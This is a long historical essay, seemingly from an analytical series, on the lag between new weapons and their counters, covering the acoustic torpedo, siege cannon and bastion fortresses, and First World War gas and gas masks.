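# How long defenders took to counter new weapons, from siege cannon to missiles

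## What counts as a counter, and when the clock starts and stops

A new weapon that defeats an existing defence gives the attacker an advantage until the defender has an effective counter in service. This has taken weeks in some wars and decades in others. Seven cases, from the siege guns of the fifteenth century to today's anti-ship and ballistic missiles, show how defenders countered new weapons and what delayed them. The cases are also relevant to whether defenders would soon be exposed for longer or for less time if AI sped up weapons development.

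The time between a new weapon and its counter is hard to measure, as the German acoustic torpedo of the Second World War shows. Ordinary torpedoes of the time ran on a set course, but this one turned towards the sound of a ship's propellers once it came close enough, so it only had to pass near its target. German submarines (U-boats) first used it in force on 20–22 September 1943, against two convoys in the North Atlantic. They sank six merchant ships and three escorting warships, and US Navy analysts, in *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, credited the new torpedo with at least two of the three escorts.

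The Canadian navy began work on a decoy against German acoustic torpedoes on 21 September 1943, tried it at sea the next day and was distributing 400 sets within days, according to Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs*. The decoy was a set of metal bars that clashed noisily as a ship towed them through the water. By that account, the defence took about a week. But Allied intelligence had known since early 1943 that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo, and an American noisemaker was in production by July. Escorts did not generally have the gear until the end of the year, and the Allies did not confirm in trials against captured torpedoes that it worked until October 1944.

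### The terms

A countermeasure is any device, tactic or organisation that reduces the effect of a weapon. The definition has to be this broad because the simplest counter to the acoustic torpedo, slowing down, needed no equipment. A ship is so much quieter at 7 knots than at 15 that slowing down cut the torpedo's homing range to about a fifth. Countermeasures often have drawbacks. Slowing down made the ship an easier target for ordinary torpedoes. The towed noisemaker, another countermeasure, hampered the ship's turns with its towline and interfered with the sonar that the crew used to find the submarine.

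A counter-countermeasure is a change by the attacker that restores the weapon's effect. German engineers developed a version of the torpedo meant to defeat the towed decoys, but Germany surrendered before they had finished testing it. U-boat captains reportedly had orders not to fire the existing model near a noisemaker unless they were almost in the target's wake. If they obeyed, the noisemaker protected ships simply by preventing most shots.

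The noisemaker is an example of soft kill, which means deceiving or jamming a weapon's guidance. Hard kill means destroying the incoming weapon, which Allied engineers also tried to do with nets, rotating barriers and explosive streamers meant to set the torpedo off early. These devices were fragile and awkward to handle, and the navies never issued them. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) describes equipment on some modern armoured vehicles that detects and tracks an incoming rocket-propelled grenade and responds automatically by either method.

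Soft-kill counters are hard to date because their successes often leave no trace. A decoyed torpedo usually ran down astern of the ship, and nobody on board knew it had been there. The Allies counted 51 probable hits by acoustic torpedoes up to the end of the war in Europe, but they had no count of the shots, so they could not work out the leakage, the share of attacking weapons that get through a defence.

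The vulnerability window is the time from the first effective use of a new weapon until a counter in general service has brought losses back to a tolerable level. This is narrower than the "windows of vulnerability" that the political scientist Van Evera (1998) describes in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, which are periods when a state that expects to fall behind a rival has reason to fight early. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, separates offence dominance, which an aggressor can exploit throughout a conflict, from the temporary advantage that a side gains by attacking. A weapon whose window closes gave its owner only a temporary advantage.

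### Setting the clock

The clock can start at the weapon's invention, at the defender's first warning of it or at its first effective use. It can stop at the first answer, at general issue or when losses return to a tolerable level. The first answer is the earliest countermeasure that reduces losses at all, and it is often improvised. General issue is the point when most of those exposed have the countermeasure. For the acoustic torpedo, the measured delay can be a week or a year and a half, depending on which start and stop are used. In the table, the successful German running trials of summer 1942 stand in for invention, and the Canadian sets count as the first answer.

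| Clock starts at | Until the first answer, late September 1943 | Until general issue to escorts, about the end of 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| German running trials, summer 1942 | over a year | about a year and a half |
| Allied warning, early 1943 | about eight months | most of a year |
| First effective use, 20 September 1943 | about a week | a little over three months |

Invention is usually the worst point at which to start the clock. Many weapons spend years as ideas or prototypes, and defenders can hardly counter a weapon whose makers have not settled its final form. The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013) takes up an observation by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that surprise can arise both in the laboratory and in the passage from concept to fielded product. A rival may know the science well and still be surprised by how fast the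 other side gets it into service.

Starting the clock at the first warning instead shows how well the defender used what it knew. The National Research Council distinguishes capabilities that a navy sees coming for years, and may still fail to prepare for, from those that appear within hours to months. The distinction is useful, but warnings are hard to date and can be wrong. In the summer of 1943 prisoners told the Allies that the torpedo's hydrophones (underwater microphones) sat along its sides. This false report strengthened an American belief, based on theory, that a ship needed to tow only one noisemaker. The British, working from other information, planned on two.

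First effective use is easier to date, because that is when losses begin and someone records them. Counting from first use of any kind can give a longer time. A few U-boats went to sea with an earlier, slower acoustic torpedo in March 1943 and fired few of them. Starting the clock then would add six months to every figure in the bottom row of the table.

Each case below gives several of these dates where the record allows, and the count starts at first effective use unless stated otherwise. This makes defenders who had warning look faster than they were, because it leaves out the work they did beforehand. Equipping the Atlantic escorts took three months, but it relied on months of earlier study and on a noisemaker that navies already towed to sweep acoustic mines.

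If the clock stops when a counter reaches general issue, the date depends on who counts as exposed to the weapon. Merchant ships took 19 of the 51 probable hits, but in the last months of the war the Allies were still only considering whether to give them noisemakers, so general issue never reached merchant crews.

A tolerable level of losses is even harder to establish. Hits on escorts jumped in May 1944, after the larger ships had their noisemakers, and one of the ships hit was towing one. Over the whole period the torpedo hit 32 antisubmarine ships, of which 7 were towing noisemakers and 22 probably had no countermeasure in use. We can't conclude from those numbers that the noisemaker worked without knowing how many ships of each sort were fired on. The October 1944 trials are much better evidence. In 20 runs with captured torpedoes, the latest American noisemaker gave good protection,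 and an earlier model failed only once, when its sound output was erratic.

### The stages of a lag

The design lag is the time a defender needs to devise a counter. The deployment lag is the time needed to build it, install it and train people to use it. Recognising the threat comes before both and can take longer than either, partly because after someone notices the threat, someone with a budget still has to accept that it needs a counter.

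The American experience with roadside bombs in Iraq shows how much time can pass between a counter becoming available and troops receiving it. Mine-resistant vehicles have a V-shaped armoured hull, and a Marine in one was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than a Marine in an armoured Humvee, the standard light vehicle. In *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process*, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2008) found that the Pentagon had known of the threat and the vehicles before the insurgency began in 2003. Third- and fourth-generation designs were already available.

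Marine commanders in the field asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles on 17 February 2005. The command handling the request stopped processing it in August because the head of the Marine Corps had chosen the armoured Humvee as the immediately available answer. The Humvee did not adequately protect its occupants from a bomb exploding underneath. The Secretary of Defense made mine-resistant vehicles the Pentagon's top acquisition priority on 2 May 2007, more than two years after the request. The design lag was close to zero throughout, and by November 2008, about eighteen months after the Secretary's decision, the programme had built and shipped 12,073 of the vehicles to the theatre.

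The National Research Council divides the response to a new capability into six phases: scanning for threats, assessing them, setting priorities and choosing among options, planning resources, fielding the answer, and the response of the forces themselves. The first four come before anything reaches the troops. The Council also quotes the Defense Science Board's finding that "Rarely is there a case of true surprise", since someone has almost always given a warning that others ignored. This seems true of the mine-resistant vehicles. The finding calls for some caution, though, because reviewers who look back after a disaster will find the one warning that proved right more easily than the many that did not.

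Production can also delay a counter. The Marine Corps did not formally identify a need for truck armour in Iraq until January 2004, two months after the US Army began its own programme. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that suppliers then could not deliver enough armour-grade steel before the Marines deployed in March, and the trucks went out with only limited protection.

Installation and training are often important parts of a counter. Foxer, the British decoy, used two noisemakers held apart by rudder-like diverters that were hard to make and handle. Its designers thought it had a better chance once they learned that naval crews, rather than merchant crews, would be using it. Escort captains also had to learn to keep a U-boat more than 20 degrees off the bow, because a torpedo fired from nearly dead ahead could hit the ship before reaching the decoy.

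The stages overlap, and a defender with warning can finish some of them before the first shot. Where sources give dates for each stage, those dates are therefore more informative than a single total time.

### The offence-defence balance, and Levy's objection

Scholars of international relations have mostly asked the broader question of whether a given period favoured attackers or defenders in general. They call this the offence-defence balance, but disagree about what it is.

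Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender spends 100 and the attacker must spend 300 to beat it, the ratio is 3, and a higher ratio favours the defence. They assume that both sides use their resources about as well as they can. This assumption excludes differences in skill, but also most of the lag, because a defender that takes two years to order a vehicle already on the market is not using its resources as well as it can.

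Van Evera defines the balance as the relative ease of aggression and of defence against it. He proposes measuring it either by the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, or by the resource advantage an aggressor would need for a given chance of success. His version includes geography, social structure and alliances as well as weapons and doctrine, so a new torpedo could sink many ships without changing the balance much.

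In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy reviewed attempts to classify the previous eight centuries as favouring offence or defence, and concluded that the ambiguity of the offensive/defensive balance as a concept undermined them. He showed that earlier writers had defined the balance variously by the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources each side must spend and the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that is plausible under one of these definitions can be implausible under another, or true by definition.

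The objection still has force, because Hammes and Van Evera measure different things. Hammes judges that the offence has generally dominated conventional combat since the Second World War, but he is writing about tactics. Van Evera counts only the taking and holding of territory, and by that measure the defence could easily have dominated in the same decades, because nuclear weapons made it harder to conquer a great power.

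Timing one counter to one weapon avoids part of this problem. A historian can establish when escorts began towing noisemakers without deciding whether 1943 favored offense or defense, and two historians who disagree about the date can check the same records. Levy himself thought that some of the narrower variables included in the balance might be useful separately. In the cases that follow, "the balance" means only how much a defender must spend or do to offset a given effort by an attacker. One way to measure it is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the defender's cost of defeating one more weapon with that weapon's price.

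The end of the window depends on a judgement about when losses have become "tolerable", and an admiral counting convoys may reach it long before an escort's crew does. Crediting a counter with reducing losses also requires evidence that it caused the drop. The U-boat campaign was weakening through 1944 for many reasons, so hits by acoustic torpedoes might have become rarer even if no ship had ever towed a noisemaker.

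## Siege cannon and the bastion fortress, 1450–1550

In the earliest of the seven cases, the stone walls of Italian towns and castles could no longer keep out an army with good siege guns. Defenders eventually responded with the bastion fortress, or *trace italienne*, a low, thick-walled work with pointed projections, called bastions, from which they could fire along every stretch of wall. Italian engineers had developed much of the idea before the French invasion of 1494, which is usually said to have made it necessary, but building the fortresses took far longer.

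### Why the old walls failed

Medieval builders expected attackers to climb the walls with ladders, so they built high. With the same stone and labour, a higher wall had to be thinner, and European masons usually built two skins of stone with loose fill between them. Catapults gave them little reason to change. The historian Devereaux explains in *Collections* that catapults mostly smashed battlements and towers and only occasionally opened a breach, and that castle builders responded to the most powerful ones by making walls about half a metre thicker. In 1500, Siena's city walls were 6 to 10 metres high and only 1 to 1.5 metres thick. A few heavy cannon shots near the base could topple such a wall.

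Guns could already breach thick walls in the 1450s, though slowly. In 1453 the Ottoman army fired some 5,000 shots at Constantinople, where the main wall was up to 6 metres thick, and took the city. Pope Pius II boasted that no wall could resist his three new guns of 1462. But Italian towns still held out for weeks or months because, as Ansani (2017) shows in *The Munitions of the Republic*, the heaviest guns were slow to move, assemble and fire. The largest bombards, as the early heavy guns were known, weighed 8 tons or more and fired stone balls of 100 to 200 kilograms. Many came in sections that gunners had to assemble on site. Three Milanese bombards travelled to Genoa in 1464 at two kilometres a day. At the siege of Otranto in 1480, the heavy guns of Naples averaged seven shots a day, which left the defenders plenty of time to repair the damage.

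By 1494 French gunmakers had dealt with most of these difficulties. They cast each cannon as a single piece of bronze, 2.5 to 3 metres long and weighing 2 to 4 tons. It fired an iron ball of about 22 kilograms. Cast iron is nearly three times as dense as stone, so the ball was about 18 centimetres across, compared with 25 for a stone ball of the same weight. The narrower bore needed less metal around it, and a longer barrel and larger charge drove the ball faster.

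Two lugs on the sides of the barrel, called trunnions, held the gun on a wheeled carriage and let the crew tilt it to aim. The crew could fire the gun from the carriage that had brought it, without first building a timber bed. Horses could pull the lighter guns, whereas the bombards had needed oxen.

### Charles VIII's march, 1494–95

Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in the late summer of 1494 to claim the throne of Naples. His army had 40 or 50 guns in Tuscany that autumn, but only eight or nine were full-sized cannon. A separate French and Milanese force, with at least 22 guns, reached the fortified town of Mordano in the Romagna on 19 October. Its gunners battered the defences from morning until night, and by the next day the attackers had taken a town that might have expected to hold out for weeks, sacked it and massacred the inhabitants.

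Nine days later, nearby Solarolo surrendered after a single shot, which missed. Piero de' Medici, the ruler of Florence, had a strong new fortress at Sarzana, but it was short of soldiers, gunners, food and money when he submitted to Charles. As Charles moved south, Montefortino fell at the first assault and Monte San Giovanni fell after eight hours of bombardment. He entered Naples in February 1495, and the last three strongholds there surrendered within twenty days.

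The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote in the 1530s that the French guns did in hours what had once taken days, and later writers have often repeated this claim. Cabinet's *French invasion of Italy, 1494*, an Oxford teaching page, says that eight of northern Italy's main strongholds were destroyed in little over a year. That is hard to reconcile with Ansani's reconstruction of the campaign, in which Charles met resistance that required a siege at only five castles between the Alps and Naples. Elsewhere, allies changed sides, towns rebelled against their rulers, and news of the massacres frightened the rest.

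Simon Pepper, a historian of military architecture who studied the sieges in Naples, denied that they were "the classic victory of new guns over old fortifications". The Castel Nuovo, the main royal castle, suffered no serious damage, although a shortage of iron balls and powder also held the French gunners back.

Pepper is probably right about the march as a whole, but Mordano and Monte San Giovanni did fall in about a day each, and governments thought the guns worth paying for. A Venetian ambassador had reported in June 1492 that they demolished walls faster than Venice's own heavy bombards, so the Italian states had more than two years' warning. Florence cast its first French-style cannon early in 1495 and had switched fully to the new pattern by 1498. Venice began production in May 1496. The new gun therefore spread among the Italian powers in about four years, and a town soon had to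 fear its neighbours' artillery as much as France's.

### Earth ramparts

Defenders first countered the new siege cannon by piling up earth. Against the old bombards, they had often raised a new rampart behind a breach while the gunners reloaded, and the sieges of Pisa showed that this could still work against the faster French guns. Pisa had rebelled against Florence, and in 1499 the Florentines attacked it with about eighty guns, which one chronicler credited with two hundred shots an hour. The assault failed, partly because the Florentines ran short of munitions. In 1500 Florentine and French guns broke down part of the medieval wall, but the attackers then met an earth rampart that the Pisans had built behind it. The Pisans held out, helped by the fact that earth shifts and packs down under a solid ball instead of shattering like masonry.

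Before the siege of Padua in 1509, Fra Giocondo, a friar and engineer working for Venice, lowered the city's medieval wall and surrounded it with a broad ditch. He placed guns low in works that projected into the ditch, so that they could fire along it. The French and their allies did little damage to the low ramparts with their cannon, and withdrew after losing many men in several assaults.

These ramparts stopped shot only if the builders packed them well. According to Pepper's *Sword and Spade* (2000), one ball at Padua went through thirty feet of loosely laid parapet and took off a commander's arm. The engineer Francesco de' Marchi later ran firing tests and found that twenty feet of well-packed earth would stop the heaviest iron balls at a hundred paces. By the 1540s engineers had a standard method. They put up a timber frame, laid bundles of twigs along the front and back, and rammed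 thin layers of earth and brushwood between them. They sieved the earth first, because a cannonball could send loose stones flying among the defenders. They pegged turf over the outside to keep out rain, which could wash out the soil and rot the timber.

Earthworks were also quick and cheap to build. Rabà (2022), in *Technological Innovation and Search for Consensus*, cites the French city of Arles, where they went up in thirteen days when the emperor Charles V invaded Provence in 1536. Ghent fortified its enormous circuit in earth and wood for less than 300,000 florins. The French soldier François de La Noue estimated that fortifying it by the formal rules of fortification would have cost more than six million and taken at least twenty years. Rabà concludes that in the last decades of the Italian Wars these simple works mattered more strategically than the great stone bastions.

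### The geometry of the bastion

Earth cannot be piled steeply, so a rampart thick enough to stop cannon had to be fairly low, which made it easy to climb. Defenders had to keep attackers off it with gunfire, so they needed to see every part of its base.

Defenders on the towers either side of a round tower cannot hit all the ground in front of it. Their lines of fire graze its curve and cross at a point beyond it, leaving a patch between that point and the tower that neither side can hit. Engineers call this patch dead ground. Attackers who reach it can dig at the wall in some safety, because a man on top has to lean out over a thick parapet to shoot straight down.

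If the tower has radius *r* and the lines of fire cross at an angle of 2θ, they meet *r*/sin θ from the tower's centre, so the dead ground extends *r*(1/sin θ − 1) out from the wall. For a tower with a radius of 8 metres, that distance is about 3.3 metres when the lines cross at a right angle and 8 metres when they cross at 60 degrees.

The angled bastion puts solid rampart on the ground that flanking fire could not reach. Its two outer faces follow the lines of fire from the neighbouring bastions and meet where those lines cross, so a gun in the next bastion can sweep the whole length of a face. Two shorter sides, the flanks, connect the faces to the main wall, or curtain, which they meet roughly at right angles. Guns in the flanks fire along the curtain and across to the neighbouring bastion. Because each bastion relies on its neighbours for covering fire, the gap between them cannot be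 longer than the effective range of the guns in the flanks.

The bastion's angled faces also helped against cannon, because many shots struck them obliquely and glanced off. The broad top of a fully developed bastion could carry heavy guns to fire at the enemy's battery. Siena learned the value of this in 1526, when papal and Florentine guns bombarded it for days and its medieval towers could not carry guns heavy enough to fire back.

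A ditch in front of the low wall restored some of its height and hid its base from distant guns. Beyond the ditch, engineers raised a gentle bank called a glacis, which sloped down towards the enemy and left little of the wall for a gunner to aim at. Attackers had to climb this slope in full view of the defenders on the ramparts. A ravelin, a detached triangular work in the ditch, shielded the curtain wall between two bastions. Its builders left the back open so that attackers who captured it had no cover from fire from the main wall.

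The bastion system depended on planning the whole circuit of walls together, which towns with old walls and little money seldom did. The architect Baldassarre Peruzzi added five bastions to Siena's medieval walls between 1527 and 1531. *L'organizzazione militare della repubblica di Siena, 1524-1555* (Pessina, 2022) describes how the wall between two of them curved inwards, so the two could not cover each other and the city had to add a gun position there.

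### Dating the lag

Engineers had worked out part of the new design before Charles crossed the Alps. Between 1487 and 1492, Florence built a new fortress at Sarzana with round corner towers, but also pointed ravelins and complex ditches. In Rome, Antonio da Sangallo the Elder started adding octagonal bastions to the papal fortress, the Castel Sant'Angelo, in 1492. These engineers were responding to the older bombards, and the French guns made their work more urgent.

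The table uses two end dates for the defenders' response. The first is 1500, the date of Pisa's rampart, which is counted here as the first answer to siege cannon. The second is December 1535, when the Fortezza da Basso in Florence, a complete, permanent fortress of the new kind, received its garrison. The second date is late, since Devereaux places the first mature examples around the first decades of the sixteenth century.

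| Clock starts at | Until earth held at Pisa, 1500 | Until the Fortezza da Basso, 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of Constantinople, 1453 | 47 years | 82 years |
| Pointed works at Sarzana, begun 1487 | 13 years | 48 years |
| Mordano, 1494 | 6 years | 41 years |

Bastions became widespread later still. Few of Europe's greatest cities had a complete ring of them before 1600, more than a century after Mordano. A ruler who made it a priority could build a single fortress quickly. The Fortezza da Basso took 20 months, with as many as 1,500 men on the site each day. City walls took much longer. Verona was fairly rich and Venice was pressing it to finish, but work on its walls lasted from the mid-1520s into the 1560s.

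Lucca began thickening its walls with earth in 1513 and completed its ring in 1650. The work took so long partly because the city was building while the design was still changing. Between 1516 and 1525 it built large round gun towers, which were out of date by the time they were finished. It started again with angled bastions in the 1540s but left stretches of medieval wall between them, because brick facing was expensive. Around 1590 Lucca consulted Alessandro Farnese, Spain's commander in the Low Countries, who judged that the city could fall within four days under any of the schemes then proposed. He recommended plain rammed earth. The engineer who took over the works agreed that the brick facing "served only for show".

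It is therefore hard to give a single date for the end of the vulnerability window, which closed town by town. A few weeks of digging could protect a town for a while. By the early seventeenth century, attackers in the Low Countries needed nine months to take Breda and three years to take Ostend. An army could no longer take one fortress after another in a single season.

Many Chinese cities had hardly any period of vulnerability to siege cannon. Their builders had long made walls by ramming earth in layers and facing it with stone. Such a wall had to be very thick at the base to reach any height, and if a cannonball broke the facing, the packed earth behind it stayed in place. Devereaux contrasts these walls with European ones and suggests that Chinese walls stayed thick partly because Chinese armies used stone-throwing engines in groups of dozens or even hundreds. If so, a defence against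 these engines also happened to work against cannon. The argument relies more on how the walls were built than on a count of sieges, and thick walls did not protect a city from hunger or treachery.

### What the fortresses cost

A full ring of bastions could easily cost more than a government could afford, as it did in Rome. In the 1540s Antonio da Sangallo the Younger built the first of eighteen bastions planned for the city's 18-kilometre circuit. It cost 40,000 scudi, whereas the estimate for all eighteen was 450,000, or 25,000 each. At the price of the first, the ring would have cost 720,000. The popes abandoned the plan and concentrated on the Castel Sant'Angelo, the Vatican quarter and later the Janiculum hill, so less than a fifth of the old perimeter was ever modernised.

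Pessina went through the republic of Siena's records and disputes the common view that it ruined itself by building fortifications. Judith Hook argued that view in 1977, and the military historian Geoffrey Parker took a similar one. The largest of Peruzzi's bastions cost 2,000 scudi, while the treasury's highest known total spending in a single year was 70,000 scudi, in 1529. An earth bastion at the port of Talamone cost only 50 scudi. In the last war, which began in 1552, Siena granted about 1,000 ducats to fortify Lucignano and 4,000 each to Chiusi and Montalcino. Soldiers cost far more. In April 1554 alone, the king of France sent 80,000 scudi to pay the troops defending the republic.

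The figures make it unlikely that cash spent on walls destroyed Siena, but they understate the burden. Neighbourhood companies and householders paid for many repairs that the treasury did not record, and the government conscripted labour. In January 1553 it twice ordered every able-bodied citizen to dig. The republic was close to bankruptcy in any case. It had struck pure copper coins to help pay for Peruzzi's bastions, and the coins caused further problems.

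Some of the money also went to waste. The Spanish authorities knocked down the 2,000-scudi bastion in 1551 to make room for a citadel from which to control the city. The Sienese drove out the Spanish garrison in August 1552 and began demolishing the citadel, then changed their minds and completed the side that faced outwards.

### Fortresses and field armies

Siena surrendered in April 1555 because it had run out of supplies. The armies of Charles V and the Medici duke of Florence had failed in every attempt to take it by force. The city held out for almost nine months after its allies lost their field army at Marciano in the summer of 1554. According to Pessina, this shows that fortifications allowed a small state to resist a much stronger enemy.

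The same siege also fits Parrott's opposite argument in *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe* that a fortress could do its job only together with an army able to relieve it. He thinks historians have been too ready to believe what rulers said about impregnable walls. Lesser Italian princes built citadels partly for prestige and could not afford the army as well. A fortress without an army attracted the great powers. France and Spain put garrisons into Piacenza, Casale and Pinerolo, often to stop each other from doing so, and the princes who owned these citadels lost much of their freedom. Nine months was a long time to hold out, but it was useful only if a relieving army was coming. Parrott's argument is stronger on this point, although a town without proper walls would not have held out for nine months.

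Parker argues more broadly that the new fortresses made European armies grow, because besiegers needed more men to surround them and more time to take them. The evidence from the first years does not support this. Florence hired about 8,000 infantry against Pisa in 1499, the same number as for the siege of Pietrasanta fifteen years earlier, though Pisa did not yet have a full circuit of bastions.

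The American historian John Lynn tested the claim on France and disputed the link between the new fortress design and larger armies. He separated the influences that Parker combines, among them the shape of the fortress, the length of the siege lines around it, the size of the forces on each side, the number of sieges and the number of troops in garrisons. His work on the later seventeenth century even suggests that fortresses could reduce the need for soldiers. France was short of money, and its engineer Vauban built a line of fortresses along the frontier so that the country could defend itself with fewer men, at a cost of about 17 per cent of the budget.

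## Chlorine gas and the gas mask, 1915–1918

Britain gave every soldier in its army in France a gas helmet within eleven weeks of the first chlorine attack, whereas bastions had taken generations to spread across Europe. The helmet was a flannel bag soaked in chemicals, and it worked fairly well against chlorine. Germany then turned to gases that the helmet did not stop, and in 1917 to mustard gas, which injured men even when their masks were working.

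### Ypres, 22 April 1915

German gunners had tried gas before, with little success. They fired irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914, but the British learned of it only after the war. In January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians near Bolimów, west of Warsaw, but the shells failed in the cold. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders in the front trenches and letting the wind carry it to the enemy lines.

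In *Gas and flame in modern warfare* (1918), Samuel Auld, a chemist who became a British gas officer, wrote that a gas used as a weapon had to be very poisonous, cheap to make in bulk, easy to compress for transport and heavier than air, so that it stayed near the ground. Preferably, it would also not react with other things on its way to the enemy. Chlorine met all of these criteria except the last.

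The Germans had thousands of chlorine cylinders in place by 10 March, but waited weeks for a suitable wind and eventually moved many of them to another part of the line. Meanwhile, British shells burst a few cylinders, and spies and prisoners told the Allies about the plan. In mid-April an intelligence summary included a deserter's story about tanks of poison gas in the German trenches. Auld, who was in the line near Messines, recalled that nobody believed it.

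British commanders had known about the preparations for several days but assumed the attempt would fail. Even an officer who took the warning seriously would hardly have known how to respond. In *Through Clouded Eyes*, the historian Cook quotes a Canadian battalion's second-in-command, who could not guess where the gas would come from, how to recognise it or what precautions to take.

Late in the afternoon of 22 April, German pioneers opened 5,730 cylinders along a 6-kilometre front north of Ypres and released about 149 tonnes of chlorine. The cloud rolled over two French divisions, one of them Algerian, and the men who could still run fled. This left a gap in the line, which Cook puts at 1.5 kilometres and the National WWI Museum and Memorial puts at five miles (8 kilometres). The larger figure may cover the whole stretch the two divisions had held. The Germans captured more than 1,800 prisoners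 and 51 guns, and kept the ground for two and a half years.

The Germans had not prepared to go further. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German general staff, wanted the attack mainly to hide the movement of troops to the Eastern Front, which Robson puts at eleven divisions. He later admitted that the surprise had been very great but that the necessary reserves were not ready. The infantry had orders to take one ridge and did not go beyond it, which gave the Canadians next to the gap time to move across and block it.

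### Wet cloths, pads and helmets

The first countermeasure came two days later, on 24 April, when a second cloud moved towards the Canadians. By then they had noticed a green tarnish on their buttons and realised that the gas was chlorine. Officers told the men to urinate on cloth and breathe through it. Cook writes that this generally saved those who did it, because the urine partly neutralised the chlorine. The Canadians kept firing through the haze and gave up some ground, but their line held. They lost close to 6,000 men in three days to gas and conventional weapons together.

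Chlorine was easy to neutralise for much the same reason that it was harmful. It reacts readily with the moisture in the airways, forming hydrochloric acid that injures the lungs, but it reacts just as readily with cheap chemicals in a wet cloth. The most useful of these was sodium thiosulphate, or "hypo", which photographers used to fix prints. Hypo turns chlorine into chloride, which is harmless to breathe through:

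Na₂S₂O₃ + 4Cl₂ + 5H₂O → 2NaHSO₄ + 8HCl

This reaction also produces acid, so the cloth needed washing soda (sodium carbonate) to neutralise it:

Na₂CO₃ + 2HCl → 2NaCl + H₂O + CO₂

At first the army had only cotton pads. Lord Kitchener, the Secretary of State for War, asked the women of Britain to make them, and they produced 30,000 in the first 36 hours. Troops began to receive the pads on 3 May, but nothing held them in place, so the men had to stuff them into their mouths. The Black Veil respirator, which followed on 20 May, was a pad of cotton waste soaked in hypo, washing soda, and glycerin to keep it moist. Soldiers tied it on with a length of veiling.

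The Germans attacked again on 24 May. Auld describes one regiment that had seen the first attack and drilled hard with its respirators. It stood in the thickest part of the cloud and came through almost unharmed, while the battalions on either side had serious losses. Elsewhere, some soldiers took off their pads to wet them again and could not breathe through them afterwards because they had not wrung them out. Two or three badly gassed men had strapped the pads across their chests and told a medical officer that they were wearing their respirators.

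Inventors also suggested ways to destroy the cloud itself. Tests showed that fires along the trench did not lift it and that gunpowder charges hardly dispersed it. Many people proposed spraying it with ammonia, but Auld calculated that neutralizing the gas from 1,000 cylinders would take more than 40 tons of the strongest solution. At that rate, the cloud of 22 April would have needed about 230 tons, whereas a mask had to clean only the air that one man breathed.

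The Hypo helmet made this much easier. A Canadian sergeant reported seeing Germans with what looked like flour bags over their heads, though Auld doubted that the Germans had ever worn them. Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland, developed the idea. The helmet was a flannel bag with a window, soaked in the same solution as the pads, and the soldier tucked it into his collar. Because he breathed through the whole bag instead of a small pad, the cloth could be thinner and let air through more easily.

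The army issued 2.5 million Hypo helmets in June 1915, and by 6 July every British soldier in France had one, according to Cook. The chemicals in the helmets stung the eyes and burned the forehead, and the windows clouded over and often cracked.

The weather gave the British more time to improve their protection. The wind in Flanders usually blows east, towards what were then the German lines, and after 24 May the Germans released no more gas clouds on the Western Front until December. The British army used the interval to train its troops. It appointed chemists as instructors, each responsible for at least 100,000 men, and made soldiers wear their helmets in real gas to show them that the helmets worked. Units hung up shell cases as alarm gongs, since a man in a helmet could not blow a whistle.

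### Phosgene and the charcoal filter

The next German gas was phosgene, which is almost invisible and harder to smell than chlorine. A man who had breathed it might feel well for hours and then collapse and die. Phosgene also reacts with fewer substances than chlorine, so the hypo solution was no longer enough.

This time the British acted on their warnings. They obtained notes from secret lectures to German officers, which described a plan to release chlorine mixed with 20 per cent phosgene in Flanders that December. Their chemists chose sodium phenate, made by dissolving carbolic acid in caustic soda, because it reacts with phosgene. Sodium phenate also destroys flannel, so the new P helmet had two layers of cotton flannelette. The carbon dioxide in a man's breath would have used up the caustic soda, so he breathed out through a rubber valve. The army issued the helmet in November.

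On 19 December 1915 the Germans released the mixture along three miles of front near Ypres. It caused more than a thousand casualties, but the British line held easily. Auld, a gas officer who examined the attack, insisted that the helmet had never failed. He said men had put it on too late, or had smelled its carbolic acid, mistaken the smell for gas and pulled the helmet off. His claim of a perfect record needs some caution, because he was writing in 1918, partly to reassure recruits, and Cook mentions reports that some men died with their helmets on where the gas was densest. Both accounts still attribute most of the casualties to helmets that men put on late or took off early.

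Early in 1916 the British added hexamine, which Russian chemists had suggested, to the cloth of their gas helmets to absorb phosgene better. The Germans responded by packing their cylinders closer together to make a denser cloud. In an attack at the end of April 1916, the British had 1,260 gas casualties, of whom 338 died. Some men in the new PH helmet could get enough air only by keeping completely still. The cloth could not hold any more chemicals without weakening the protection against chlorine, so the British could not go on for long adding a new chemical for each new gas.

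A charcoal filter avoids this problem because it does not need a different chemical for every gas. Specially prepared charcoal is full of tiny pores, and a single gram can have hundreds of square metres of internal surface. Gas molecules stick to this surface through weak attractions that act between all molecules, a process called adsorption. Most war gases have larger and less volatile molecules than the oxygen and nitrogen in air, so they stick much more strongly. The charcoal therefore traps many poisons while letting air through, and it can stop gases its designers never tested. It holds small, volatile molecules such as prussic acid less well, so the British mixed in granules of lime and permanganate that react with them.

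According to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, the Germans already had a mask with a charcoal filter small enough to fit on the face piece. The first British version, the large box respirator, was so bulky that the army gave it only to specialists such as machine gunners. The small box respirator followed in August 1916. The soldier carried its filter in a satchel on his chest and breathed through a rubber tube, with a clip on his nose. The respirator weighed 1.5 kilograms, and its filter lasted about forty hours.

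All British troops had the small box respirator by January 1917, 21 months after the first attack. They clearly trusted it more than the PH helmets they were supposed to keep as spares. The army complained that its men had lost some nine million of the helmets but almost none of the new respirators.

### How attackers got round the mask

*Gases in Modern Warfare* (1918), an editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association, drew on a lecture by Auld to list three ways an attacker could beat a mask: use a higher concentration of gas, catch troops before they were ready, or introduce a new substance.

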